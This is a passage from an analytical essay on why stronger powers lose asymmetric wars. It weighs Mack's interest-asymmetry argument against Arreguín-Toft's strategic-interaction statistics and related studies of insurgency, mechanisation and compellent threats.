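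It is also unclear which kind of harm turned the French against the war. Mack thinks the main cause was the human, economic and political harm to the French themselves, since most of them had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans had for the Vietnamese Communists. Merom's figures cast doubt on the economic harm. French spending in Algeria peaked at 2.8 percent of national output in 1959. Total military spending fell from 10.3 percent of output in 1957 to 8.1 percent in 1961, and the economy had clearly recovered before de Gaulle began to move away from French Algeria. Between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in eight years, which Merom considers few compared with France's earlier wars or with the FLN's losses, conservatively estimated at 140,000.

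Merom puts more weight on moral disagreement. He argues that a democracy can spare its own soldiers by fighting more brutally, or restrain its methods and lose more soldiers. Some citizens will not accept the deaths, and others, often from the educated middle class, will not accept the brutality. The government may therefore have no way to win the war and keep enough support at home. This would explain why French opposition could grow while the FLN was doing less and less damage. A defender of Mack could reply that keeping 400,000 men in Algeria was a heavy burden even in a quiet year. Both explanations are plausible, and in both, the French reaction depended on more than the harm the FLN could inflict.

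### The exceptions Mack states

Most of the large powers that lost were democracies, and Mack accepts that a closed regime has advantages because it can forbid protest and hide its casualties. Even a democracy can benefit from secrecy. Mack writes that American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam but attracted far less controversy because the press could not enter the battle zones.

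Mack thinks a closed regime can still be divided, but mainly within its elite. His example is Portugal, a dictatorship that was fighting a war in its African colonies. Some of its rulers wanted to keep the colonies, while younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew this would require ending the war. In 1974, after Mack had finished the main text, a coup brought General Spínola to power, and the new government soon stopped insisting that the colonies remain Portuguese. The case supports Mack's view that censorship does not remove political vulnerability. It is harder to establish whether democracies are more vulnerable. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objects that existing studies overwhelmingly examine only democracies, leaving no comparison group.

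Settlers are another exception, because they would lose their political and economic position if the insurgents won. They press the home government to stay, and if it decides to leave, they may try to break away and fight on alone. White Rhodesians broke away from Britain. Settlers in Algeria tried to do the same and failed, and the French army's last task there was to hunt down the terrorists among them. Mack expected settler regimes to be more formidable in many ways than the far stronger empires behind them, because they would face almost no political restraint on their use of force. Insurgents have as much at stake against settlers as against a distant empire, so if settlers are harder to beat, the insurgents' high stakes cannot fully explain their victories over empires.

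A large power may also have strong interests in a conflict that doesn't threaten its survival. Mack uses this to help explain the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Czechoslovakia lay on a direct route from western Europe to the Soviet Union, which had been invaded from the west twice in the twentieth century and had lost millions of lives. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that demands for national independence would spread to their other satellites and eventually the Soviet Union. In both countries, Soviet forces crushed the resistance so quickly that political opposition had no time to build up. Both cases combine a closed regime, a strong interest and a short conflict, so they cannot show which of the three mattered most.

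Mack says his theory cannot predict pressure from other countries. In Indonesia, the critical factor was an American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands unless the Dutch settled with the nationalists. Britain faced little outside pressure during the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya. Portugal depended on its NATO allies for arms, which gave them leverage that nobody had over the Soviet Union. The Indonesian case casts doubt on Mack's conclusion that internal dissent caused the withdrawal in every asymmetric conflict where an outside power had to leave. If the American threat was critical, the Dutch might have stayed without it, however divided they were.

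Because there are so many exceptions, Mack doubts that anyone could build a general model of asymmetric conflict flexible enough to account for every outcome. He also isn't sure that anyone should try, since researchers with a model tend to force the facts to fit it.

### What the comparison can establish

Mack calls his article a "pre-theoretical perspective", meaning a guide to the questions researchers should ask about each war. It has worked well as a guide because it directs attention to the large power's politics, which military studies had largely ignored. But he also writes that the costs of a long war will "inevitably" produce widespread opposition, a claim too strong for his comparison to support.

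The main difficulty with Mack's argument is his choice of cases. He reports that the war was deeply divisive for the large power in every case where the insurgents won. Testing whether division causes defeat would also require checking how divisive long wars were when the large power won, but he says little about such wars. He mentions Malaya, where Britain faced an insurgency drawn from the Chinese population and deeply divided from the Malays, but only as an exception to his point about national unity.

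Mack avoided statistics because he thought there were too few asymmetric conflicts to test by themselves, and that studies which mixed them with other wars would hide the pattern. Total wars tend to unite a country while limited wars tend to divide it, so an average over both could show no effect. He saw some promise in following a single war through many periods, but admitted that this method had so far produced very modest results.

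He also takes the insurgents' survival as given, because he wants to explain how those who survive go on to win. Suppose that 30 of every 100 insurgent movements survive long enough to wear down a large power, and that 24 of those 30 win. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that insurgents win 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 24 percent. Mack's argument is about the 30 survivors. High stakes may help a movement survive that long, but so do mountains, forests, foreign supplies and a population willing to hide fighters, and he does not try to work out how much each contributes.

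Mack's forecasts give a small test of his argument. In 1974 he predicted that Portugal would withdraw from its colonial wars and Britain from Northern Ireland, and he thought only the timing and manner were uncertain. Portugal's colonies were independent by the end of 1975. Britain never withdrew, although the Irish Republican Army (IRA) remained undefeated for more than twenty years and kept inflicting damage. Mack knew that Northern Ireland's Protestant majority would resist a withdrawal, much as settlers had elsewhere, but he seems to have underestimated how much their resistance would matter.

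### Three objections and the replies to them

Arreguín-Toft's first objection is that relative power is a poor guide to interest. A state that sees itself as the leader of the free world may believe that its position depends on saving a distant ally. Leaders may also fear that one small defeat will lead to others, as the British did in South Africa. A state's determination to win may grow during a war, even if it cared little about the territory beforehand. He argues that the United States limited its war in Vietnam because it feared Chinese intervention, and that its interest there was much greater than Mack's theory implies.

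A defender can point out that Mack expected governments to say that vital interests were at stake. In his view, whether they are right hardly matters, because the outcome depends in the long run on what the war's opponents believe and how much political influence they have. French leaders sincerely thought Algeria was vital, and France left anyway. The reply is sound, but it weakens the theory's main attraction, which was that before a war began, an analyst could infer each side's resolve from the difference in power. The analyst also has to know how many people will reject the government's view of the stakes, and may not find out until those people have forced it to withdraw.

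Merom raises a similar problem about the weaker side. He argues that the Kurds and Tibetans suffered at least as much as the Algerians and did not lack courage, yet failed to win independence. He also points to the nations of eastern Europe and the Baltic, which waited for Soviet power to collapse before demanding independence. The second example is less damaging to Mack's argument, since Mack had said that people resist only when they think resistance can work. But if willingness to fight depends on the chance of success, it depends partly on the balance of power and cannot be a wholly separate force that overcomes that balance.

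Another objection is that political vulnerability takes effect only in a long war, and unequal stakes do not explain why some asymmetric wars last for years while others end in weeks. Mack's answer was that insurgents survive by using guerrilla warfare and other unconventional methods. Arreguín-Toft replies that weaker sides do not always fight as guerrillas, and that some who do still lose quickly. The best defence of Mack is that he claimed only that opposition will grow if the insurgents last and keep inflicting losses. That reading makes his argument consistent, but the argument still cannot be used to predict which wars the large power will lose.

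Finally, weaker sides have won more often over time. By Arreguín-Toft's count, they won about 12 percent of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1849 and 51 percent between 1950 and 1999. If a given difference in power always produces the same difference in stakes, their share of wins should not have risen this much.

Mack noticed the change, and his article suggests a partial reply. In the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, local forces often met European armies in open battle and lost so quickly that the public at home had no reason to object. The Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–1922 were long and bitter, and both produced opposition in Britain. On this reading, large powers were always politically vulnerable, but few of their opponents used to last long enough to benefit. The reply is persuasive, though it means that weaker sides began to win more often because they got better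 at surviving, not because they had more at stake than before. Arreguín-Toft can accept nearly all of it. He agrees that political vulnerability drove the United States out of Vietnam, but argues that it takes effect only when victory takes longer than the stronger side expected. In his theory, that depends on how the two sides choose to fight.

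## Ivan Arreguín-Toft's statistics on two centuries of unequal wars

Mack thought there were too few asymmetric wars to test statistically. Arreguín-Toft found 197 of them, mostly in the Correlates of War data set, a standard list of wars since 1816. In a 2001 article and a 2005 book of the same name, he argued that the outcome of such a war depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies match, a thesis he calls strategic interaction. If he is right, a weaker side could win without caring more about the war than its opponent did, if it fought in a way that made the stronger side's power hard to use against it.

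### Which wars count as unequal

Arreguín-Toft measures each side's power by multiplying its population by its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because a great power has commitments elsewhere. A war qualifies if the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's, which means the full figure must be at least ten times as large. The war must also have killed an average of 1,000 people a year in battle, and he leaves out the few wars in which the balance of forces changed dramatically during the fighting.

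In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. Multiplying population by armed forces gives the United States a figure about 100 times North Vietnam's, or 50 times after the American figure is halved. Arreguín-Toft then adds the allies that sent combat troops and arrives at a ratio of 53 to 1.

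Multiplying the two numbers makes the gap look wider than either does alone. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers passes the threshold. The Russo-Japanese War qualifies, although Japan was not a small power.

The measure also leaves out wealth, weapons and training. In the book, Arreguín-Toft concedes that ignoring nuclear weapons and sea power causes some distortion, but he thinks the effect on the overall analysis is marginal. The effect on particular wars can be large. The article's appendix records the Second Opium War, the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 and the Six-Day War of 1967 as defeats for the stronger side. The "weak" winners were Britain and France, Japan, and Israel, which all had fewer people than their opponents but better forces. Britain did not beat China because it had more to lose.

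### Four strategies and their pairings

Arreguín-Toft assumes that the stronger side attacks and the weaker side defends, and he gives each side two possible strategies. The attacker can choose direct attack, which tries to capture or destroy the enemy's armed forces, or barbarism, which is the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by harming civilians. Barbarism includes murder, torture, concentration camps and the bombing of targets with no military value. The defender can choose direct defence, using its army to stop the attacker's army, or guerrilla warfare, avoiding battle while making the attacker lose soldiers, supplies and, above all, time.

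Arreguín-Toft classes direct attack and direct defence as direct approaches because they target the enemy's capacity to fight. He classes guerrilla warfare as indirect because it targets the enemy's will, and barbarism as indirect too, though it can also destroy capacity.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Pairing | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Same approach | Stronger side, quickly |
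| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Opposite approach | Weaker side, slowly |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Opposite approach | Weaker side, slowly |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Same approach | Stronger side, quickly |

If the small state in the reservoir dispute lined up its 8,000 soldiers in front of the dam, the large state's 200,000 would crush them. If the 8,000 scattered into the hills and raided supply convoys, the large army would have no massed force to attack, and its shelling would kill villagers whose relatives might then join the guerrillas. The large state could instead bomb the small state's cities while the small state's army stayed in the field, but Arreguín-Toft argues that bombing tends to stiffen resistance, as German bombing did in London. Barbarism works better against guerrillas because they depend on civilians for food, information and recruits, and on terrain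 for shelter. An attacker ruthless enough to remove both can defeat them, as Russia did in the Murid War, partly by felling Chechnya's forests.

Guerrilla fighters cannot protect their own farms, towns and families, so they leave much of what they value under enemy control. In 1870, after Prussia had beaten its armies, France considered a guerrilla war. It had the terrain and popular support for one, but it surrendered when it faced the loss of Paris. High stakes can therefore discourage a weaker side from using the strategy that gives it the best chance of winning.

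### What the figures show

Stronger sides won 76 percent of same-approach wars, and weaker sides won 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. If strategy had no connection with the outcome, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Arreguín-Toft also checked whether outside help explained the result, and found that weaker sides that received none were still three times as likely to win an opposite-approach war as a same-approach one.

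The revised figures in Arreguín-Toft's book are almost the same. Stronger sides won 76.8 percent of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, and weaker sides won 63.6 percent of the 22 wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches.

Those percentages amount to 14 weaker-side victories in opposite-approach wars and 35 in same-approach wars, so well over half of the weaker sides' victories came in wars that the theory predicts they would lose. Always betting on the stronger side would give the right answer in 124 of the 173 wars, while knowing both sides' strategies and following the theory would give it in 130. A mismatch of strategies seems to improve a weaker side's chances a great deal, but it is too rare to account for most of the upsets.

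Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years on average and same-approach wars 2.69. Same-approach wars were shorter, as the theory predicts, but 2.69 years is not the quick victory it predicts. The length of a war could also affect which approach the weaker side uses. Guerrilla war often begins after a regular army has lost, so a weaker side that collapses within a month has no time to start one.

If delay defeats the stronger side, the weaker side should do best in the longest opposite-approach wars. Based on the start and end years in the appendix, the 14 such wars that weaker sides won lasted 4.9 years on average, and the 8 they lost lasted 3.8. This is mild support from very few cases. The appendix also lists a ten-year war, from 1876 to 1886, that the Apache lost to the United States.

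Because the article merges four pairings into two, it does not show how well each prediction did separately. This matters most for barbarism against guerrillas, where the theory predicts that the weaker side will lose despite choosing the indirect strategy that Arreguín-Toft recommends. He qualified that prediction in the article, warning that barbarism may win a war and ruin the peace, as in Algeria. He went further in a comment under Richardson's *Book Review* (2011) in Small Wars Journal, writing that barbarism should work in theory but that he had found it does not in practice. His four pairings also leave out conciliation, the attempt to win people over, which he called the other main indirect strategy in the same comment.

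### The Vietnam War

Arreguín-Toft chose Vietnam as a case study because he considered it the strongest case for Mack's argument. In Mack's reading, the United States had less at stake than North Vietnam, failed to coerce it, and withdrew when the American public would no longer tolerate the war. Arreguín-Toft instead divides the American war of 1965–1973 into four overlapping contests, each with its own pairing of strategies.

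In March 1965 the United States began a bombing campaign called Rolling Thunder, which was meant to hurt North Vietnam enough to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. According to McNamara's reports, the destroyed targets had no military value. The North Vietnamese feared and hated the bombing but never considered changing their war aims because of it. The campaign ended shortly before the American election of November 1968.

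On the ground, American troops met regular North Vietnamese and Viet Cong units in pitched battles and nearly always destroyed them. The North's leaders studied these battles and concluded that they could win only when the forces were very unevenly matched in their favor. They ordered their troops to get so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not fire safely, and they shifted more resources to the guerrilla war.

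The army relied on search-and-destroy missions against the guerrillas. Regular units tried to find enemy concentrations and wipe them out with heavy firepower, which also killed many civilians and turned potential allies in the South against the Americans. The Marines did better in the north of South Vietnam by posting platoons alongside village militias and patrolling outwards until the protected areas met. Their method worked, but it took years and showed that South Vietnam's government could not protect its own people.

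The last contest was the effort to cut the guerrillas off from the population. Officials forced villagers into fortified "strategic hamlets", then often stole the money and supplies meant for them, and many villagers began to support the Viet Cong. The Phoenix programme, which identified and killed Viet Cong leaders, was much more effective. Nguyen Co Thach, a later Vietnamese foreign minister, admitted that it "wiped out many of our bases" in the South. Arreguín-Toft classes both programmes as barbarism, though of the mildest kind, and counts this contest as an American victory.

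All four contests therefore went as his theory predicts. The United States lost the bombing campaign and the search-and-destroy war, where the two sides' approaches were opposite, and won the pitched battles and the campaign against Viet Cong leaders, where they were the same. These four results do not easily explain the outcome of the war. He judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, yet the war went on for four more years and the United States left without securing its main aim, a lasting non-communist South Vietnam.

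Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book for IRSEM, a French military research institute, thinks this concession undermines the thesis. He argues that if the communists lost the military contest but won the war by holding out, each side's will to continue decided the outcome, not the match of strategies. Arreguín-Toft answers that the military victory came too late, because the two contests the Americans lost had already used up their public's patience, particularly since their leaders had promised a quick success.

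This is a reasonable answer, but it brings his reading very close to Mack's. They still disagree about where resolve comes from. Arreguín-Toft attributes the North's resolve to nationalism and anger at the bombing, not to its weakness. He cites the journalist Stanley Karnow's observation that the raids brought people who may have disliked communist rule into the resistance. If so, American strategy produced some of the resolve that defeated it, and an analyst could not have inferred that part from what each side had at stake in 1965.

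Arreguín-Toft's detailed account of what the Americans tried explains why they failed to win before opposition grew, which Mack's reading mostly leaves unexplained. But Mack's reading is better for the last four years, from 1969 onwards, because by Arreguín-Toft's own account the North expected American opinion to force a withdrawal and was ready to suffer until it did.

### One strategy and one result for each war

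For his statistics, Arreguín-Toft had to assign the Vietnam War a single pairing of strategies. He writes in a note that he averaged the war's four contests and classed it as opposite-approach because a direct attack on guerrillas had decided it, but his appendix lists it as same-approach. Whichever label is the mistake, two of the contests fit each one, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which contest was decisive without knowing who won.

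Most wars don't pose this problem, since about 78 percent had only one pairing, while 17 percent had several in succession and 6 percent had several at once. When pairings followed one another, Arreguín-Toft used the last. This rule can mislead, because Mao's followers planned to begin as guerrillas and fight conventional battles once they were strong enough. Guerrillas who won this way would be recorded as a weaker side that won with a direct defence. He replies that merging the phases makes the test harder for his theory. When he counts each phase separately, the weaker side wins 23 percent of same-approach phases and 78 percent of opposite-approach ones. That result is stronger, but the phases of one war are not independent, and someone has to judge who won each of them.

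His definition of barbarism has a more serious flaw. A strategic bombing campaign counts as barbarism if the attacker keeps accepting civilian deaths after its own damage assessments have cast considerable doubt on whether the bombing works. A campaign that was plainly succeeding would not meet this test. Some bombing is therefore coded as an opposite approach partly because it is failing, and that failure then counts as evidence for the theory that predicts it.

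The results of the wars are also open to dispute. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the Korean War is a loss although it ended close to where it began. This is defensible if the weaker side only wanted to survive, but it credits weaker sides with more victories than the ordinary meaning of the word allows. Other decisions favor the stronger side. He records Cyprus as a British win, whereas Mack lists it among the large powers' defeats. Cyprus is also one of eight conflicts that he says bribes, amnesties, power-sharing or reforms helped to settle, and the question of who won such conflicts may have no single answer.

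The date at which a war's outcome is judged can matter just as much. According to the publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book, his theory explains how the United States won in Afghanistan in a few months when the Soviet Union had lost there after a decade. But the Taliban returned to power in 2021. A stronger side may quickly defeat its opponent's regular forces and later lose the war.

Finally, neither side chooses its strategy at random. Guerrillas need rough country or a friendly border, and people willing to feed and hide them. Those advantages might help them win whatever the attacker did. People who accept the loss of their farms and towns to keep a guerrilla war going are also likely to be unusually resolved, so part of the apparent effect of strategy may be due to resolve. Stronger states sometimes turn to barbarism because gentler methods have failed. The barbarism category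 would then include more wars that were already going badly, making barbarism look less effective than it is.

Arreguín-Toft's partial defence is that armies cannot change strategy at will. The United States had trained and equipped its forces for a war against the Soviet Union in Europe and sent much the same forces to Vietnam. To that extent, the American strategy was not a response to the Viet Cong. The weaker side usually has more choice, so the defence covers only the stronger side's strategy.

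### Whether strategy explains the rise in weaker-side victories

Arreguín-Toft attributes the rise in weaker sides' victories to imitation, while Mack's theory has trouble accounting for it. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz had argued that competing states copy whatever works. In Arreguín-Toft's account, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union copied blitzkrieg, or fast armoured warfare, after the Second World War, while rebels in Algeria, Indochina, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao's guerrilla warfare. When these armies fought such rebels, the two sides used opposite approaches, and the stronger side lost more often.

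This can explain the trend only if opposite-approach wars became much more common. Their share of all wars rose from 5.9 percent to 22.2 percent. The table gives the book's count of weaker-side wins. The last column shows how often weaker sides would have won in each period if they had won at their overall rates for the two centuries, which were 24 percent in same-approach wars and 63 percent in opposite-approach wars.

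| Period | Opposite-approach wars | Actual weaker-side wins | Wins predicted from strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 11.8% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 20.5% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 34.9% | 30% |
| 1950–1999 | 22.2% | 51.2% | 33% |

For the final period, the calculation is 0.222 × 63 + 0.778 × 24, or about 33 percent. The change in strategies predicts a rise of 6 or 7 percentage points, and the actual rise was 39. The book's revised win rates give a similar prediction, a rise from 26 percent to 32.

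Weaker sides also began to win far more of the same-approach wars, which the calculation does not account for. Schu reports that they won 7 percent of these wars in 1800–1849 and 32 percent in 1950–2003. He concludes that some other factor must be helping weaker sides whatever the pairing of strategies. He also asks why only the weak should learn from other people's wars, when strong states can study them too.

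The appendix to the article supports Schu's point. Weaker sides won 2 of the 30 same-approach wars it lists from the first half of the nineteenth century, and 11 of the 30 with a known result after 1950. After 1950 they also won 7 of 8 opposite-approach wars, for a total of 18 victories in 38 wars, or 47 percent. If they had still won same-approach wars at the earlier rate, they would have had 9 victories, or 24 percent. By this more generous estimate, the spread of opposite approaches accounts for about a third of the rise.

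The explanation still falls short when missing information is taken into account. The appendix gives no strategies for 27 of its wars. Six of these were after 1950, and weaker sides won four of the six. If all six were opposite-approach wars, the share of such wars after 1950 would be 32 percent, and the table's prediction would rise only to about 36 percent.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that weaker sides won more often by imitating Mao. More than half of the rise came in wars that began before 1950, and imitation of Mao cannot explain the increase between the early and late nineteenth century.

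Part of the rise in same-approach victories comes from the way he classified the wars. Of the 11 after 1950, three were Israel's wars with more populous Arab states. Another three had no clear winner: Korea, the 1965 war over Kashmir, and the border fighting between China and Vietnam in 1985–1987. Without these six, weaker sides won 5 of 24, or 21 percent, which is still three times the early rate. The five remaining victories were in Algeria, Vietnam, Eritrea, Afghanistan and Chechnya. In all but Eritrea, the stronger side was a large power that pulled out while it still had the means to fight.

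Schu notes that Arreguín-Toft admits Afghanistan is an exception to his theory. Soviet forces turned to barbarism and seriously damaged many guerrilla groups, which under the theory should have brought victory, but the Soviet Union withdrew. Algeria is a similar case. These wars seem to support Mack's mechanism more than a mismatch of strategies.

A study by Noriyuki Katagiri offers something of an independent check. *Adapting to Win*, a review of his 2015 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes his analysis of 148 wars between insurgents and foreign states since 1816. Insurgents who fought only as guerrillas won 16 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those who fought only conventionally. The most successful insurgents started with guerrilla fighting, then built the institutions of a state, and then moved to conventional war. Katagiri reports success rates of 80 and 100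 percent for the two versions of this sequence, though there were few wars of either kind.

He classifies only the insurgents' strategy and leaves out the American war in Vietnam, so his results neither replicate nor refute Arreguín-Toft's. They do raise a doubt about the advice to fight indirectly, because the insurgents with the best record ended up fighting directly. They also show the same change over time. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, insurgents who fought only as guerrillas won 1 of 24 wars before the end of the Second World War and 4 of 8 since. Their strategy was the same in both periods, so something else must have changed, perhaps their opponents' methods, the support they received, or how much foreign governments were willing to bear to defeat them.

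### Why the theory keeps Mack's mechanism

Arreguín-Toft rejects much of Mack's theory, but his own argument depends on Mack's idea that stronger sides are politically vulnerable. Guerrillas who avoid battle prevent the stronger side from using its power, but they don't destroy that power. A government willing to accept the casualties and expense could keep its army in the country for fifty years. A mismatch of strategies therefore defeats the stronger side only if something makes it stop fighting, and the political vulnerability Mack described might do that.

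In the combined account, the mismatch in approach delays victory. Leaders who expected to win easily then have to send more troops or look incompetent, and opposition at home grows until they give up. If they use barbarism to limit their own losses, they risk a scandal at home or intervention from abroad. When both sides use the same approach, the fighting should end before any of this can happen, which would explain why some unequal wars end in weeks.

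The statistics cannot confirm the later steps in this account because they cover strategies, durations and outcomes, but not what each side had at stake or how much opposition its leaders faced. A weaker side may have won an opposite-approach war because the stronger side's public lost patience, because another power intervened, or because its own forces eventually won on the battlefield.

Mack and Arreguín-Toft also disagree about why long wars cause public opposition. For Mack, the public objects because the war matters too little to justify the sacrifices. Arreguín-Toft puts more weight on disappointed expectations, and he advises American leaders to prepare the public for a long war before they fight guerrillas. If he is right, an honest warning at the start could remove much of the weaker side's advantage. On Mack's account, the warning would only delay opposition, because people would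 still come to ask why they were making sacrifices for a war that mattered so little to them.

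## Other statistical studies of unequal wars and threats

Other researchers have tested explanations that Arreguín-Toft's statistics leave out, including the stronger side's aims, how it equipped its army, and what the weaker side feared would happen if it gave in. Some studied threats as well as wars.

### Aims that force alone cannot achieve

In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), the political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues that whether a major power with overwhelming military superiority loses a limited war depends on what it wants. A major power can achieve some aims by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government. Other aims require the target to change its behaviour, and the target can refuse for as long as it is willing to take the punishment. In the reservoir dispute, the large state's soldiers could capture the dam whatever the small state wanted. But to stop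 the small state's farmers from drawing water upstream, the large state would need thousands of people to comply every day.

According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a Scholars Strategy Network page summarising her 2008 follow-up study, major powers' interventions lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75 percent of the time when brute force could achieve the aim. They lasted an average of 36 months and succeeded less than half the time when the aim depended on the target's compliance.

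Sullivan argues that the more a war aim depends on the opponent's compliance, the more each side's tolerance for losses matters and the less its fighting capacity does. If so, caring more helps a weaker side mainly when its opponent can't take what it wants by force. In Vietnam, the American aim of making Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South plainly depended on Hanoi's compliance.

The two groups of interventions may also have differed in stakes. A state that wants a neighbour's territory may care more about that than about a distant government's policies. If so, some of the gap between 75 percent and less than half reflects how much the major powers wanted to win, not whether they needed anyone's cooperation. The length of the wars is similarly ambiguous, because a three-year war gives opposition at home time to grow.

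### Armies that cannot identify their enemies

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tried to explain why governments have become much worse at defeating insurgents. They studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas and at least 1,000 people died in battle. They counted a government as the winner if it destroyed the insurgent organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. Great powers won about 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Other states won 80 percent before and 33 percent after.

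The second decline is hard to reconcile with Mack's theory. Many of those other states were fighting rebels on their own soil, where the government had a great deal to lose and could not withdraw, so a low stake in a distant war can't explain why they also began to lose.

Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, counted only foreign powers' campaigns and found a smaller decline in the rate of military success, from 72 percent before 1946 to 48 percent afterwards. But a foreign power can win the fighting and still concede, as France did in Algeria.

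Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies bought or seized most of their food where they were fighting, so their soldiers dealt constantly with local people and got to know them. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and needs many of its soldiers to run its vehicles. It therefore learns less about the population and finds it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. When it punishes civilians along with insurgents, people have less reason to stay out of the insurgency.

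Railways provide a partial test of this explanation, because they reduced armies' dependence on local supplies before tanks and lorries existed. On a scale where 2 is a government win and 0 is a loss, armies that lived off the land averaged 1.68, and those that also used railways averaged 1.41. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

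For wars after 1917, Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before each war. They estimate that going from the least to the most mechanised armies lowers the chance of victory by 50 percent. Fighting as a foreign occupier lowers it by 59 percent, and facing insurgents who have both foreign aid and a refuge across the border lowers it by 87 percent. These figures are hard to take literally because the margin of error on the last one extends to a fall of 119 percent, which is impossible. They are more useful as a rough ranking, with outside support for insurgents having the largest effect.

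More mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones even within the same decade, so the general decline doesn't fully explain the result. Mechanisation also doesn't look much like a sign of low resolve, even though governments buy armoured vehicles partly to keep their soldiers alive. The heavily mechanised states include Afghanistan, Angola and Yemen, and mechanisation has almost no correlation with how democratic a state is.

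This study's closest test of interest asymmetry is its result for occupiers, who can leave without losing their own country. Lyall and Wilson treat occupation as a rough proxy for nationalist feeling among the insurgents. Occupiers did worse than other governments after 1917 but not before, although they could leave in both periods. The effect also loses statistical significance when the analysis allows for countries with unusually good or bad records. That check may be too severe, because it sorts countries by the outcomes the study is trying to explain.

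Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one vehicle for every 10 soldiers, and the 101st Air Assault Division had one for every 68. The 101st, with 20,000 soldiers, sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. A task force of 35,000 that included the 4th averaged 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. The 101st gathered better information and had more success against the insurgency.

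Both divisions fought the same war for the same government, so a difference in American stakes cannot explain their results. But the local people may have differed, since the 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals. Some of the evidence on what soldiers learned comes from a survey of only 25 people, and one author had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans.

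### How often strong states' threats succeed

Every threat depends on the target's compliance, so if Sullivan is right, strong states should have trouble with threats too. A compellent threat is meant to make the target do something, such as leave a piece of territory, while a deterrent threat is meant to stop it from acting. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets fully complied in 41.4 percent of cases.

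Threats from states that outspent their targets on the military succeeded less often than threats from states that spent less.

| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

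These are simple percentages that don't adjust for other differences between the cases. They also count partial compliance as failure, so if a strong state demanded a whole province and got most of it, its threat would count as having failed.

A failed threat also does not mean that the weaker side prevailed, because the resolve that led it to reject the threat may not help it in the war that follows. In 1990 Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove it out. Sechser records such cases separately, as objectives that a state achieved by force after its threat failed.

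The threat data do not include a measure of resolve. Zeev Maoz's 1983 paper *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816–1976* compared resolve directly with military capability and found resolve the better predictor of who won. But across 160 years of disputes, resolve is difficult to measure except through what states did, such as who started the dispute and how far each side escalated. A state may escalate because it cares more, or because it has more ships nearby and expects to win. A measure based on conduct also does little to show whether the weaker side usually has more resolve, as Mack's theory requires.

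### Fear of the next demand

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that strong states' threats fail because the target worries about what will happen if it gives in. A weak state that yields may gain a reputation for yielding, and a strong state is well placed to make further demands.

Suppose a large state demands an island that a small state values at 10, and refusing would lead to a war in which the small state would lose 18 in all. If the island were the only demand, the small state would hand it over. But if giving way would invite further demands that take another 12, its total loss would be 22, so it refuses. The large state could still get the island by offering compensation worth 5, which would reduce that loss to 17. But if it wrongly estimates the loss from further demands at 6, it will think the small state would lose only 16 by giving way. It will then offer nothing, and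 the small state will refuse.

Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely. In his model, a strong state can get its way even against a target that worries about its reputation, if the strong state recognises the worry and either compensates the target or demands less. He illustrates this with the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939, and Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* draws the parallel with Ukraine in 2022. In both cases the threats failed, and the invasion that followed met much fiercer resistance than most people had expected.

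This is a version of the commitment problem, since the large state cannot bind itself to stop at the island. As in Mack's argument, the difference in power raises what the weaker side has at stake. But Mack's argument requires the strong side to care little, while Sechser's large state may want the island badly and still fail to get it by threats. The accounts also imply different remedies. A believable promise to make no more demands should persuade Sechser's small state to yield, but it would not make the public in Mack's large state any keener to fight.

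The threat data are consistent with Sechser's explanation but aren't a test of it. Sechser notes that several studies of deterrence have found that stronger states' threats succeed more often, the reverse of his result for compellent threats. A state that obeys a deterrent threat gives up nothing it already has, so it has less reason to fear that its opponent will make further demands. The contrast may also arise because people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

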